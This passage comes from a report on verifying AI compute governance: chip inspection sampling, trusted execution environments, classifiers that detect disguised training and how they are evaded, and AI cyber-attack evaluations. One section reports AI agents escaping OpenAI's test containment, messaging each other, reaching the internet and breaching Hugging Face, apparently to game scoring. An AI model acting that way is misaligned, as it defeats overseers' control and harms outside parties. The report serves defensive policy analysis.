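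| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | TRL 7–9: working prototypes or products exist | Cloud providers' usage and billing records; workload classification (cooperative users); power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; refusing cloud access; export controls; licensing based on companies' reports |
| Near-term | TRL 4–6: needs engineering but no basic research | Workload classification (users who try to evade it); identity checks on cloud customers; location checks in software; chip registries; remote attestation with commercial TEEs; external limits on the size of chip clusters; controls on the whole chip supply chain |
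| Requires R&D | TRL 2–3: plausible but no working prototype | Counting computations on the chip; attesting AI workloads in TEEs; cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model; claims certified by a sealed guarantee processor; remote attestation that resists states; off-switches in chips; remote disablement; licensing enforced by hardware |
| Speculative | TRL 1: concept only | Training runs that start only when several parties sign; networking limits built into chips; political acceptance of remote disablement |

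The ratings are Ansari's judgment alone, based on published work without a formal expert panel or independent review. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. Some mechanisms may be further along than the table suggests because of secret work by chip makers or intelligence agencies.

Ansari then considers which mechanisms would suit domestic regulation, an agreement between two states, a multilateral treaty, and industry self-regulation. Domestic regulators could start with cloud records, identity checks and the power to refuse service. A treaty would rely mainly on six mechanisms: counting computations on the chip, proof of training, guarantee processors, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. The first four still require R&D.

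Timing makes this problem worse. By an estimate that Ansari cites, mechanisms built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in April 2026, they would become widespread between late 2031 and spring 2034. Governments can require such features fairly easily as long as only a few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari expects this advantage to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. A mechanism could therefore work well but arrive after governments have lost the power to require it.

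### Three tiers and the argument for tamper evidence

Ansari also sorts the adversaries into three tiers. Commercial actors, who want to avoid license costs or reporting duties, would mostly look for weaknesses in firmware and license checks or rearrange their work to mislead a classifier. Existing defenses such as signed firmware can in principle stop much of this. Well-resourced groups outside government, working in countries that tolerate them, could also physically attack some chips with equipment that anyone can buy. Nation-states have laboratories where they can open a chip and probe and edit its circuits.

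Against the first two tiers, Ansari asks only that cheating cost more than complying. Against states, the aim is for an attack to leave evidence that someone can find later, as in nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA (2022), says the purpose of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty is to verify that states keep their obligations, so as to prevent them from diverting nuclear energy to weapons. Its inspectors can't shut down a reactor remotely, so they rely on the prospect that other governments will find out about a violation.

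This argument replaces an engineering requirement, which nobody can currently meet, with one that inspectors might be able to meet. It depends on inspectors getting access to the chips and on other governments responding to what they find. It works less well against a backdoor inserted during manufacture, which may leave no broken seal. To find one, inspectors would also have to cut sample chips open and compare their circuits with the approved design, a kind of analysis that Ansari mentions.

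The tiers have no budgets or deadlines, and they do not appear in the readiness table. A reader can look up whether remote attestation is near-term, but not whether it would hold against a criminal group with $1 million. Answering that would require a full adversary statement and an attack tree.

### One mechanism with two ratings

Workload classification is currently deployable when users cooperate. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. Nobody had systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work, so workload classification was rated only near-term for that case.

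Two teams have since run such tests. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier to detect ML training from readings such as power draw and memory use, collected from nine models of Nvidia chip. Over five rounds, they invented ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognize them, ending up with 20 families of evasion. The final classifier was 98.2% accurate overall. To imitate an adversary using a new disguise, they also withheld one family at a time from the classifier's training. Accuracy on the withheld families averaged 95.2%, excluding evaders who had studied the classifier's inner workings. Against those evaders, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%.

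The classifier caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several chips, which is encouraging because the largest training runs use thousands. However, the biggest machines in the tests had only eight chips. False alarms could also be a problem, because the classifier mistook about 3% of the samples of other work for training in the pooled tests. At that rate, checking every chip once in a data center with 10,000 honest chips would produce about 300 false alarms, so the verifier would have to look for chips that trigger repeated alarms.

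The results apply fairly directly to a customer who rents chips from a cloud company, because the company controls the software that takes the readings. An owner who controls that software can report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari therefore make their result conditional on hardware that protects the readings from tampering, signs them and verifies the monitoring program. They describe their work as moving the difficulty from machine learning to hardware security. Their classifier can't be rated more feasible against a hostile owner than the hardware it depends on.

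Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoid relying on the owner's software by measuring the current in a chip's power cable with the verifier's own probe. They recorded 17 AI models and 25 other workloads on one Nvidia H200 and told training, other AI work and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training. A classifier that had not seen the disguise it was tested on still caught at least 99% of the training for three of them, but between 48% and 88% for the fourth, depending on the model. An extra rule raised the result for the fourth to at least 98%, but they designed the rule for that disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the system would handle a new one.

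Their experiment also provides evidence for the cost standard. The four disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. A run that normally uses $10 million of chip time would cost an extra $4 million to $23 million. A company trying to save $1 million in compliance costs would have no reason to do this, but a state that badly wanted the model might pay. The verifier would need access to the building and probably a continuous presence there. Nobody has yet shown that the results hold for other chips or for a whole data center.

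Ansari also gives remote attestation two ratings. A governance system that builds on today's commercial chips is rated near-term, while a version that can withstand a state that possesses the chips is rated as requiring R&D. A company can buy the first version today, and if it advertises "remote attestation" to a treaty negotiator, the negotiator may think the second version exists.

### How many chips to inspect

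Tamper evidence is useful only if someone looks for it. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that inspectors choose a random sample of chips by their identifiers, get access to them from the data center's operator, and check them for tampering. The inspections should often be at short notice so that the owner can't prepare.

If a share *f* of the chips has been altered and inspectors examine *n* chips at random, the probability that the sample contains at least one altered chip is about

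1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a fraction *f* of the chips is altered, each inspected chip has a 1 − *f* chance of being untouched, and the owner escapes detection only if all *n* inspected chips are untouched. With 1% of the chips altered and 300 inspected, the probability of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95.1%. This formula is approximate because inspectors don't examine the same chip twice. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), a paper on tampering with AI model files, proves that the formula doesn't overstate the chance of detection for samples of this kind. If there are 10,000 chips in total, the exact figure is 95.3%.

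Inspectors may examine an altered chip without noticing the alteration. If they spot only a share *d* of the altered chips they examine, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ. If they spot half, the 95% chance of detection falls to about 78%.

| Share of chips altered | Chips inspected | Detection if inspectors spot every altered chip | Detection if they spot half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 96% | 79% |
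| 1% | 300 | 95% | 78% |
| 1% | 600 | 99.8% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 300 | 26% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 95% | 78% |

Inspecting twice as many chips makes up for missing half of the altered ones, but only if the misses are independent. Suppose instead there is a 50% chance that the inspectors' equipment can't detect this kind of alteration at all. Inspecting 300 chips then gives about a 48% probability of detection, and no larger sample can raise it above 50%. An inspectorate in this position should spend its money on better equipment or a second method of examination.

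By the same arithmetic, if inspectors wrongly flag 1% of untouched chips, an honest owner has a 95% chance of at least one false accusation in a sample of 300. Treaty inspectors would need a slower, more reliable examination for chips that fail the first one, and a rule for chips that the owner can't produce. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which analyzes audits of private records, notes that the auditor must count an item nobody can reveal as a failure, or the audit won't detect it.

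The same analysis shows that random audits are weak when only a few items are bad. If each item has a 10% chance of selection, an auditor will select at least one of fifty bad items more than 99% of the time, but a single bad item only 10% of the time. Whether this matters depends on how many chips the adversary needs. The IAEA has a similar problem with nuclear material. Krieger and Burr's *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* explains that the agency's sample sizes depend on the probability of finding at least one defective item if enough are defective to add up to a "significant quantity" of material. A chip inspectorate could likewise base its sample size on the number of chips given in the adversary statement. If a forbidden training run needs 10,000 chips and the owner has 100,000, then *f* is 10% and inspectors need to examine only 29 chips for 95% confidence.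 If the owner has a million chips, *f* is 1% and they need to examine 299, so owners with large lawful stocks can hide the same amount of cheating more easily.

Shavit calculated how many inspections it would take to catch a forbidden training run. Under this proposal, each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model it is training, and a single relevant snapshot is enough to expose the run. If a chip saves one every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of saving at least one in a month. This probability plays the same role in the formula as the chance that inspectors spot an altered chip. If an owner has 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 24,300 inspections a year for a 90% chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 language model. They would need only 60 for a run 400 times as large, because it would occupy many more of the chips.

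Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide and aimed to catch any training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. That would take 232,000 inspections a year, or about 232 inspectors if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. The number of inspections rises in proportion to the number of chips, so the estimate needs updating as the world's stock grows.

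The chance of detection needed for deterrence again depends on the adversary. In the earlier example, the licensed cloud company would give up its plan at a 9% chance of detection, and the shell company only at about 95%. If 1% of the chips are altered and inspectors recognize every altered chip they inspect, inspecting 10 chips would deter the cloud company, but deterring the shell company would take 303. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI services, calculates that checking 10 of 1,000 blocks of a computation has about a 65% chance of exposing a provider that altered 100 of them. It argues that this deters cheating because a single detection permanently destroys trust. That may be true of an established provider, but losing trust would matter little to a company that plans to dissolve next month.

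### Trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are a good test case for reaching a feasibility verdict because companies already sell them, attackers have broken them, and experts disagree about what this means for AI governance.

Commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs) are designed mainly for cloud computing, where cameras and locked cages protect the machines from physical tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that Nvidia does not claim its version, Confidential Computing, withstands sophisticated physical tampering, and Ansari reports that the industry generally treats such attacks as out of scope. In 2025 researchers broke commercial TEEs using physical attacks that the makers had placed out of scope. A treaty designer who assumed that these products could resist their owners would have relied on protection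 that the makers never claimed to provide.

Gloria Z, a fellow at MIRI whose post does not necessarily reflect the institute's views, divides the remaining problems into three groups. The first group, hard problems with known solutions, includes software bugs, outdated versions, and attestation reports that omit a setting affecting what the program does. Z also puts physical and side-channel attacks in this group, reasoning that years of attempted break-ins and repairs can build confidence. The second group has clear solutions that need effort and cooperation, such as publishing chip designs, opening up supply chains, and giving up some speed for security. The third has no settled solution.

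The post calls hardware auditability the biggest problem. Buyers can't see how a chip maker designed and manufactured a chip, so they can't confirm that it protects its secrets or has no backdoor. If an auditor inspected the factory, everyone would still have to trust the auditor. Yet the post treats auditability as a very large task, not a fundamental limit. It places open chip designs in the group that needs effort and cooperation, because projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for security components, and some commercial products use them.

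The problems without a settled solution are more serious for a treaty. One is the reliance on the chip maker's keys. A remote party trusts an attestation report because the maker has certified the key that signed it. Anyone who can certify keys could produce valid reports for software that never ran, without having a chip. Rival states are unlikely to accept this if all the makers are based in one of those states. Several parties could each hold a key, or the chip's identity could depend on its physical traits, but neither idea is a finished design.

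The other is completeness. A TEE can attest to the program inside it, but the machine may be running a second program elsewhere. MIRI's post considers a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second, whose operator hides 1% of its capacity. At 10¹⁷ operations per second, the hidden part would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict limit in MIRI's proposed treaty, in about 116 days. Every attestation report could be genuine during that time. Better protection for the TEE's secrets would not solve this, so a verifier would have to compare the reports with power use and network traffic, or give the chips surprise tasks that they can complete only if they have spare capacity.

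Defenders of TEEs argue that people read too much into past failures. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on the Flashbots forum, attributes much of this record to a lack of demand for stronger designs. Intel's SGX once protected memory against an attacker who replaces current data with an old copy, but Intel removed the protection because it slowed the chip. Most customers, according to the post, won't give up more than a few percent of performance for security. The most rigorous hardware security research has focused on simple devices such as bank cards and SIM cards, but recent advances make it easier to apply the results to complex chips. The post also suggests having independent laboratories examine random samples of chips for backdoors, and combining devices from different manufacturers so that one dishonest supplier can't compromise the whole system.

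This argument is a convincing reply to people who think TEEs can never be secure, because if a maker removed a protection to gain speed, a buyer who accepts a slower chip could have it back. The argument is less helpful for a feasibility verdict that includes a date. The post doesn't estimate when stronger TEEs for AI chips will be available or what they will cost, and Flashbots has a stake in the answer because it builds systems that use TEEs. The post also says that most people who deploy current TEEs know about the exclusion and put them in the cloud to prevent arbitrary physical access, but in a treaty the party that runs the cloud may be the adversary.

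Demand for stronger designs may not appear by itself either. MIRI's post expresses hope that companies selling private AI services will pay for much of the work, since their customers also want proof of what the software does. But it acknowledges that a company gains little by making its product resist extreme adversaries. Governments that want TEEs to withstand attacks by states would probably have to pay for that protection or require it by law.

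### How verdicts go wrong

An author can mistake technical readiness for security. A readiness level shows whether a technology works in the conditions it was built for. If those conditions don't include anyone trying to defeat it, even the top level isn't evidence that it would survive an attack. Workload classification was rated "currently deployable" in April 2026, although nobody had systematically tested it against evasion. Export controls have the same rating, and smugglers get around them. An author can also make the opposite mistake and treat low readiness as weak security. A chip that counts its own computations for a regulator rates low on readiness because nobody has built one, but that doesn't show that a finished version would be easy to defeat. An author can avoid both mistakes by rating readiness and resistance to the stated adversary separately.

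The opposite error is to dismiss a mechanism as useless because it isn't tamper-proof. Even after a laboratory has extracted a key from a TEE, attestation may still support a rule, depending on what the attack costs for each further chip, whether it leaves traces, and whether the adversary in question could carry it out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers TEE-based checks probably insecure against sophisticated actors with unrestricted physical access, but says they may be enough for domestic regulation. A company attacking thousands of its own chips would need specialists, equipment and the silence of its employees, and would have trouble hiding the operation from its own government.

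The same checks could provide some verification between states while engineers develop more trustworthy hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise expects minimal versions of TEE-based evaluation to be available soon, but warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states.

The Flashbots post's point that "security is not binary" is a fair answer to people who dismiss every imperfect mechanism, but it can also become an excuse for not specifying what a mechanism would stop. A more useful verdict on today's TEEs would be: "In 2026, attestation can support reporting rules for domestic companies that would lose their license if caught breaking them, provided that inspectors check a random sample of chips. It can't by itself show that a rival state is obeying a training limit, because the state could extract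 keys from its own chips or run undeclared work beside the attested program."

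## Revising the threat model as attackers gain AI tools

An adversary statement describes the attackers its author knows about. If those attackers improve, the owner of a website can change its defenses within days. But a mechanism built into AI chips has to withstand whoever is attacking while the chips are in use, which may be most of a decade after its engineers wrote the threat model.

### How long the hardware takes

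*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites CNAS estimates of 18 months to 4 years for development and a further 4 years before chips with the new mechanisms are widespread, a total of 5.5 to 8 years. If work started in January 2027, the chips would become widespread between July 2032 and January 2035. A chip bought in January 2035 and used for five years would still have to resist attacks in 2039.

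The manufacturer can fix some weaknesses after the sale by updating a chip's firmware. CNAS proposes a security module that stops a chip from running unless its firmware is up to date, so that owners can't refuse a fix. But new firmware can't add a shield around a circuit or strengthen an enclosure, and it doesn't help if the attacker has broken the module that enforces updates.

CNAS also suggests introducing the mechanisms in stages, starting with firmware for exported chips, then tamper-evident hardware, then stronger protection in later generations. That would give engineers some experience of real attacks before they complete the design. However, chips already sold would keep their original physical protection.

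### What AI systems can do in cyberattacks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of cyber tasks that a model can complete without help. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, and has timed experts on more than a third of the tasks. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time.

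In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Leaving out any one model changes the 4.7-month estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimates for the newest models are much less certain. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests were too easy to show its limits. AISI also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens (small chunks of text) per task, so the results understate what they can do with more.

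If these trends continued for the 5.5 years until the chips become widespread, the tasks would become about 300 times as long with a doubling every 8 months, or about 17,000 times as long with a doubling every 4.7 months. AISI says that its curve is not a prediction. A designer can't use it to calculate what attackers will be able to do in 2032, and should plan to revise the adversary statement.

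AISI also tests whether models can carry out a whole attack. Its simulation "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, from scouting a company network to taking it over, and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview had completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

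A harder test followed in December. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with stronger defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

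AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. But larger budgets or a human helper might have improved the models' results. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cautions that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

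A second evaluator, Irregular, found a similar jump in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which covers attacks on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. On easy tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 14% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 63%. On medium tasks, the rate rose from 15% to 30%.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* examines the case made by skeptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that GPT-5.5's release caused no catastrophe. This is a good reason not to equate test scores with damage. The lack of a catastrophe is less reassuring about a governance mechanism, because a smuggler who quietly changed a register of chips wouldn't cause one that anyone noticed.

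### What this does to a scale of people and money

On RAND's scale, an amateur (OC1) has several days and up to $1,000. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run on Zero Energy cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At those prices, $1,000 would pay for two runs with GPT-6 Astra or five with GPT-6.2 Astra. The median runs took less than two days each.

The amateur can't simply buy these attacks, because the public versions of the models have safeguards. But he or she may get around them by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The open models' safeguards barely hindered the tests. A long simulated attack cost about $46 with one open model and $1.19 with another,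 compared with $85 for the closed models. AISI warns that open models may not repeat the latest jumps in capability, so a designer shouldn't assume that everyone will have the equivalent of GPT-6 Astra within seven months.

One proposal adds AI access to the skill field of the adversary statement. The entry should state the best model the adversary can use, whether its safeguards work, and how much computing time the adversary can afford. Otherwise "one network technician" could mean a person working alone or a person directing hundreds of attacks.

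The Malaysian reseller's $100,000 would pay for more than 200 runs at $429 each. If the reseller had access to such a model without safeguards, the designer could no longer assume that it lacked the skill to attack the landmark servers and the register of chips. The mix of SL2 and SL3 measures suggested for their operator might then be too weak, even though the reseller's staff and budget hadn't changed.

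None of this shows that the reseller could copy a key out of a chip, because AISI's tests concern software and networks. Measuring a chip's power use or opening its package still requires the chip, the equipment and manual skill. AI might help with choosing what to measure or with analyzing the results, but the length of the cyber tasks it can complete doesn't show how much.

A designer can at least check how much AI help would change a score. The attack on a chip's identity key scored 23 points for the owner, including 10 for three months' work and 6 for an expert. Suppose AI cut the work to one month (4 points) and allowed a proficient person to do it (3 points). The total would fall to 14, from High to Moderate, even though the attacker would need the same equipment.

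AI could also change which adversaries attack the check. In the earlier cost tree, with its invented development cost of $20 million, defeating the check is cheaper than buying chips without it for an adversary who needs more than about 6,700 chips. If AI halved the development cost and changed nothing else, that threshold would fall to about 3,300 chips. A reviewer can repeat the calculation when someone measures the effect of AI on real laboratory work.

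### The AI system as an insider

An AI system can also be the adversary. Misaligned or compromised models might sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company, and Thiergart and colleagues include them as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defenses against state attackers to cover much of this threat, and their first draft has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models.

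In July 2026, AI agents got past OpenAI's containment controls during a test of their hacking skills, which OpenAI ran with some safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI, the test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and control their use of the network. However, the agents could download software through a shared internal service, and they found ways to use it to leave messages for each other and reach the internet. Some of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

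METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. Its three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read the transcripts. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise.

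The threat model had assumed that the agents would work separately. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, but an engineer who assessed a single agent would find only a 0.1% risk. If the agents could share what they found, one success would be enough for all of them.

OpenAI also had warnings. In late May, an internal team noticed messages between agents, as well as forbidden internet access. In early July, security staff discovered that agents had taken control of the shared service. The staff made repairs, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the July problem did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging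 Face breach* (2026) says the company failed to act on several warning signs.

This is one case under unusual conditions. Some of the tasks were impossible, and OpenAI reports that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT. The case still shows that designers should not treat an AI system inside a mechanism as a neutral tool.

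In a location check, the landmark operator might use AI agents to maintain its servers, or a verifier might use them to read reports from 10,000 chips. An agent at a data center might alter a report without its owner's knowledge, causing an honest company to submit a false one. The adversary statement should list such agents separately and include every account, tool and shared service they can reach. It shouldn't rely on penalties to deter them, because an agent doesn't hold an export license that could be revoked. The operator has to be able to detect interference and stop the agent.

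### A procedure for revising the threat model

The procedure below, including its intervals and safety margin, is the author's proposal. The evidence above supports regular revision but doesn't establish that these numbers are right.

Every adversary statement should include the date it was written, the period during which the mechanism has to work, and its next review date. Six months is a reasonable review interval for statements about attacks on software and networks. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, it grows about 2.4-fold in six months and almost sixfold in a year. Statements about physical attacks could be reviewed yearly unless new evidence suggests that AI is speeding up those attacks too.

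Some events should trigger a review immediately:

- An AI model defeats a defense similar to one that the mechanism relies on.
- An open-weight model reaches a level that previously required a closed model with safeguards.
- Researchers publish a cheaper physical attack on the chip or a similar product.
- Someone finds that an assumption is false, even if no harm has followed.
- A national security agency changes its assessment of attackers, as the NCSC did in NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

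Reviewers should not wait for a new product name before revising the threat model, since the improved version of Mythos Preview was still called Mythos Preview. At OpenAI, people in different teams knew different parts of what had happened, so one named official should receive all the warnings. That official should also have the authority to suspend reliance on the mechanism.

The designer should also leave a safety margin of one capacity step, so a mechanism meant to stop an OC3 attacker would have defenses suitable for OC4. This margin is most important in the chip, because the manufacturer can't add physical protection later. The rule is crude because RAND's steps are uneven, and it is not a forecast of how quickly attackers will improve. For a cheap check that can tolerate some losses, the margin may cost more than it is worth, and the designer could choose a shorter review period instead.

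Finally, the statement should name a fallback that begins when reviewers conclude that the margin is gone, before anyone has defeated the mechanism. The fallback must not rely on the assumption that is now in doubt. If AI-assisted attackers might be able to alter the register of chips, a second online register is a poor fallback. Requiring owners to produce randomly chosen chips could still expose missing ones. CNAS recommends basing licenses on a chip's security features and destination. A government could extend this approach by reducing the size of new licenses as confidence in the chips falls.

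The record for a location check in new chips might look like this, with the state-backed buyer as the adversary.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Written | January 2027 |
| Has to work | From the first sales, in July 2028 at the earliest, until January 2040 |
| Next review | July 2027 for servers, register and firmware; January 2028 for physical attacks |
| Expected adversary | OC4, with the best available AI models and no working safeguards |
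| Margin | Chip designed and tested for OC5; no margin for the landmark servers |
| Fallback | Random demands for sample chips; smaller licenses |
| Official responsible | Head of the licensing office |

The landmark servers need a network connection, so they can't reach SL5 and have no margin. Sample demands therefore have to begin with the first sales. The licensing office should also practice the larger program of demands every year, because it can't hire inspectors and arrange access to foreign data centers in the week after a bad test result.

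## Checking what published AI governance proposals state and omit

A reviewer who receives a proposal for a new mechanism should first check how much of a threat model it contains, because nobody can revise a threat model that the designers never wrote down. The proposals below all contain at least parts of one, though sometimes in an appendix that few policymakers will open.

### Six questions for a reviewer

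The questions follow the order in which a designer builds a threat model. The example answers concern the location check.

| Question | A sufficient answer | An answer that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who is the adversary? | A company that buys chips in order to resell them | Malicious actors |
| 2. What resources does it have? | $10 million, 100 specialists and a year | Well-resourced |
| 3. What access does it start with? | Permanent possession of the chips, but no contacts at the manufacturer | Sophisticated access |
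| 4. Which attacks has the author considered? | An attack tree, or a list with a rough cost for each attack | The chip uses strong encryption |
| 5. How much protection does the mechanism need? | Faking 10,000 chips must cost at least $100 million | The chip must be secure |
| 6. Does the verdict depend on these answers? | Feasible by 2028 against the reseller, but not against a state | Feasible by 2028 |

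A reviewer can grade each answer "yes", "partly" or "no". A "yes" means two engineers who read the answer separately would picture much the same attacker or requirement. "Partly" means the proposal addresses the question but leaves readers to supply a number or condition.

The sixth question matters even if the first five answers are good. A paper may describe the adversary carefully in its introduction and then list a mechanism as "feasible within two years" in a summary table. Other people will copy the table without the introduction, so the reviewer should check whether the table states the assumed adversary next to the verdict.

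The grades measure how much of the threat model the author states, and a fully stated threat model can still be wrong. An author who assumes a smuggler has $100,000 gets a "yes" for resources even if real smugglers have $5 million. But readers can at least dispute a stated figure, as they can the guesses in an attack tree.

### How four proposals answer

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI paper from November 2024, examines how governments such as those of the United States and China could check each other's compliance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* came out of an August 2024 workshop for researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* is the second of three reports from April 2025 on FlexHEGs, which are sealed enclosures with a built-in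 checking processor. The fourth proposal is Ansari's survey of 20 mechanisms.

| Question | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* | *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* | Ansari |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversary | Yes: "the most advanced state actors" | Yes: "states themselves become potential adversaries" | Yes: "the users themselves could be attackers" | Yes: companies, groups outside government, and states |
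| 2. Resources | Yes: "potentially billions of dollars" | Partly: "hundreds of personnel with specialized expertise" | Partly: "very significant resources" | No: the three tiers have no budgets |
| 3. Access | Yes: "with physical access to the AI chips" | Yes: "physical access to accelerators at data centers that they manage" | Yes: "people with physical access to GPUs" | Yes: states can open chips in laboratories |
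| 4. Attacks | At least partly: "if the key were extracted, the chip's location could be spoofed" | Yes: a list of six, starting with "Exploiting firmware vulnerabilities" | Yes: a list for each mechanism, such as "interfering with landmarks" | Partly: typical attacks for each tier |
| 5. Protection | Yes: raise the cost of violations "by multiple orders of magnitude" | Partly: "the cost of circumvention outweighs the benefits" | Partly: "potentially up to and including state-level actors" | Partly: tamper evidence against states |
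| 6. Verdict | Partly: today's chips may not be secure "against well-resourced nation-state actors" | Yes: for verification, it is enough for the enclosure "to be tamper-evident" | Partly: "For a friendly actor, the easiest solution may involve management software" | Partly: separate ratings for some adversaries |

All four proposals name an adversary and state that it may own the chips, so they avoid the mistake of treating the owner as the defender. They describe the adversary's resources less well. The threat appendix of *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* counts staff instead of money, and the CNAS settings refer to "very significant resources" without giving a sum.

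When a proposal is vague about an adversary's resources, words such as "tamper-proof" become vague too. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* calls a measure tamper-proof if tampering is impossible "within the capabilities and budget of any relevant threat actor". This is more modest than the usual claim that tampering always fails, and an engineer could test it, but only with a list of the relevant actors and their budgets.

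These documents list attacks but do not organize them into attack trees. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* lists six, including resetting a chip's counter of computations and stealing the keys that authorize every device. The list does not show how the costs of these two attacks differ, as an attack tree with costs would. The adversary would have to pay for the reset again on each chip, while a stolen key might work on all of them.

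The third FlexHEG report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), comes closer to an attack tree. It outlines three ways to compromise the devices: interfering with their manufacture, diverting them to a secret data center, and tampering with them inside a known one. It separately lists what the attacker might want to achieve. An analyst could turn this outline into an attack tree by choosing one goal as the root and adding the steps that must occur together. For example, someone who diverts chips to a secret data center must also tamper with them, power the building and explain why the chips have disappeared from the register.

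### An analysis that starts from an export rule

RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), by Gabriel Kulp, Daniel Gonzales and five colleagues, gives threats a larger role. According to its abstract, as reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, the paper moves from the policy objectives of export controls to the threats that mechanisms might face, then to attack vectors, and finally to protections. Lennart Heim, one of the seven coauthors, has recommended a similar order.

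According to its subtitle, the paper concerns technical features that would let the United States exempt chips from two categories of export control. That purpose defines the asset to protect, which is a chip that the government can export without enabling the uses the controls are meant to prevent. It is harder to list threats to a proposal that only calls for "making chips governable", because it isn't clear what a successful attack would achieve.

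*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* credits Kulp and colleagues with two ideas for limiting chips and works through attacks on both. In one, *offline licensing*, the chip needs a digital license to run at full speed. The license permits a certain amount of computation, a meter on the chip records usage, and the chip slows down or stops when the license runs out.

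An owner could try to forge a license, reuse an old one, or copy one license to many chips. In the proposed design, the regulator signs each license with a secret key so that the chip can recognize forgeries. Each license also carries a number to prevent reuse, and the chip rejects any license with a lower number than the last one it used. To prevent copying, each license names the one chip it is for.

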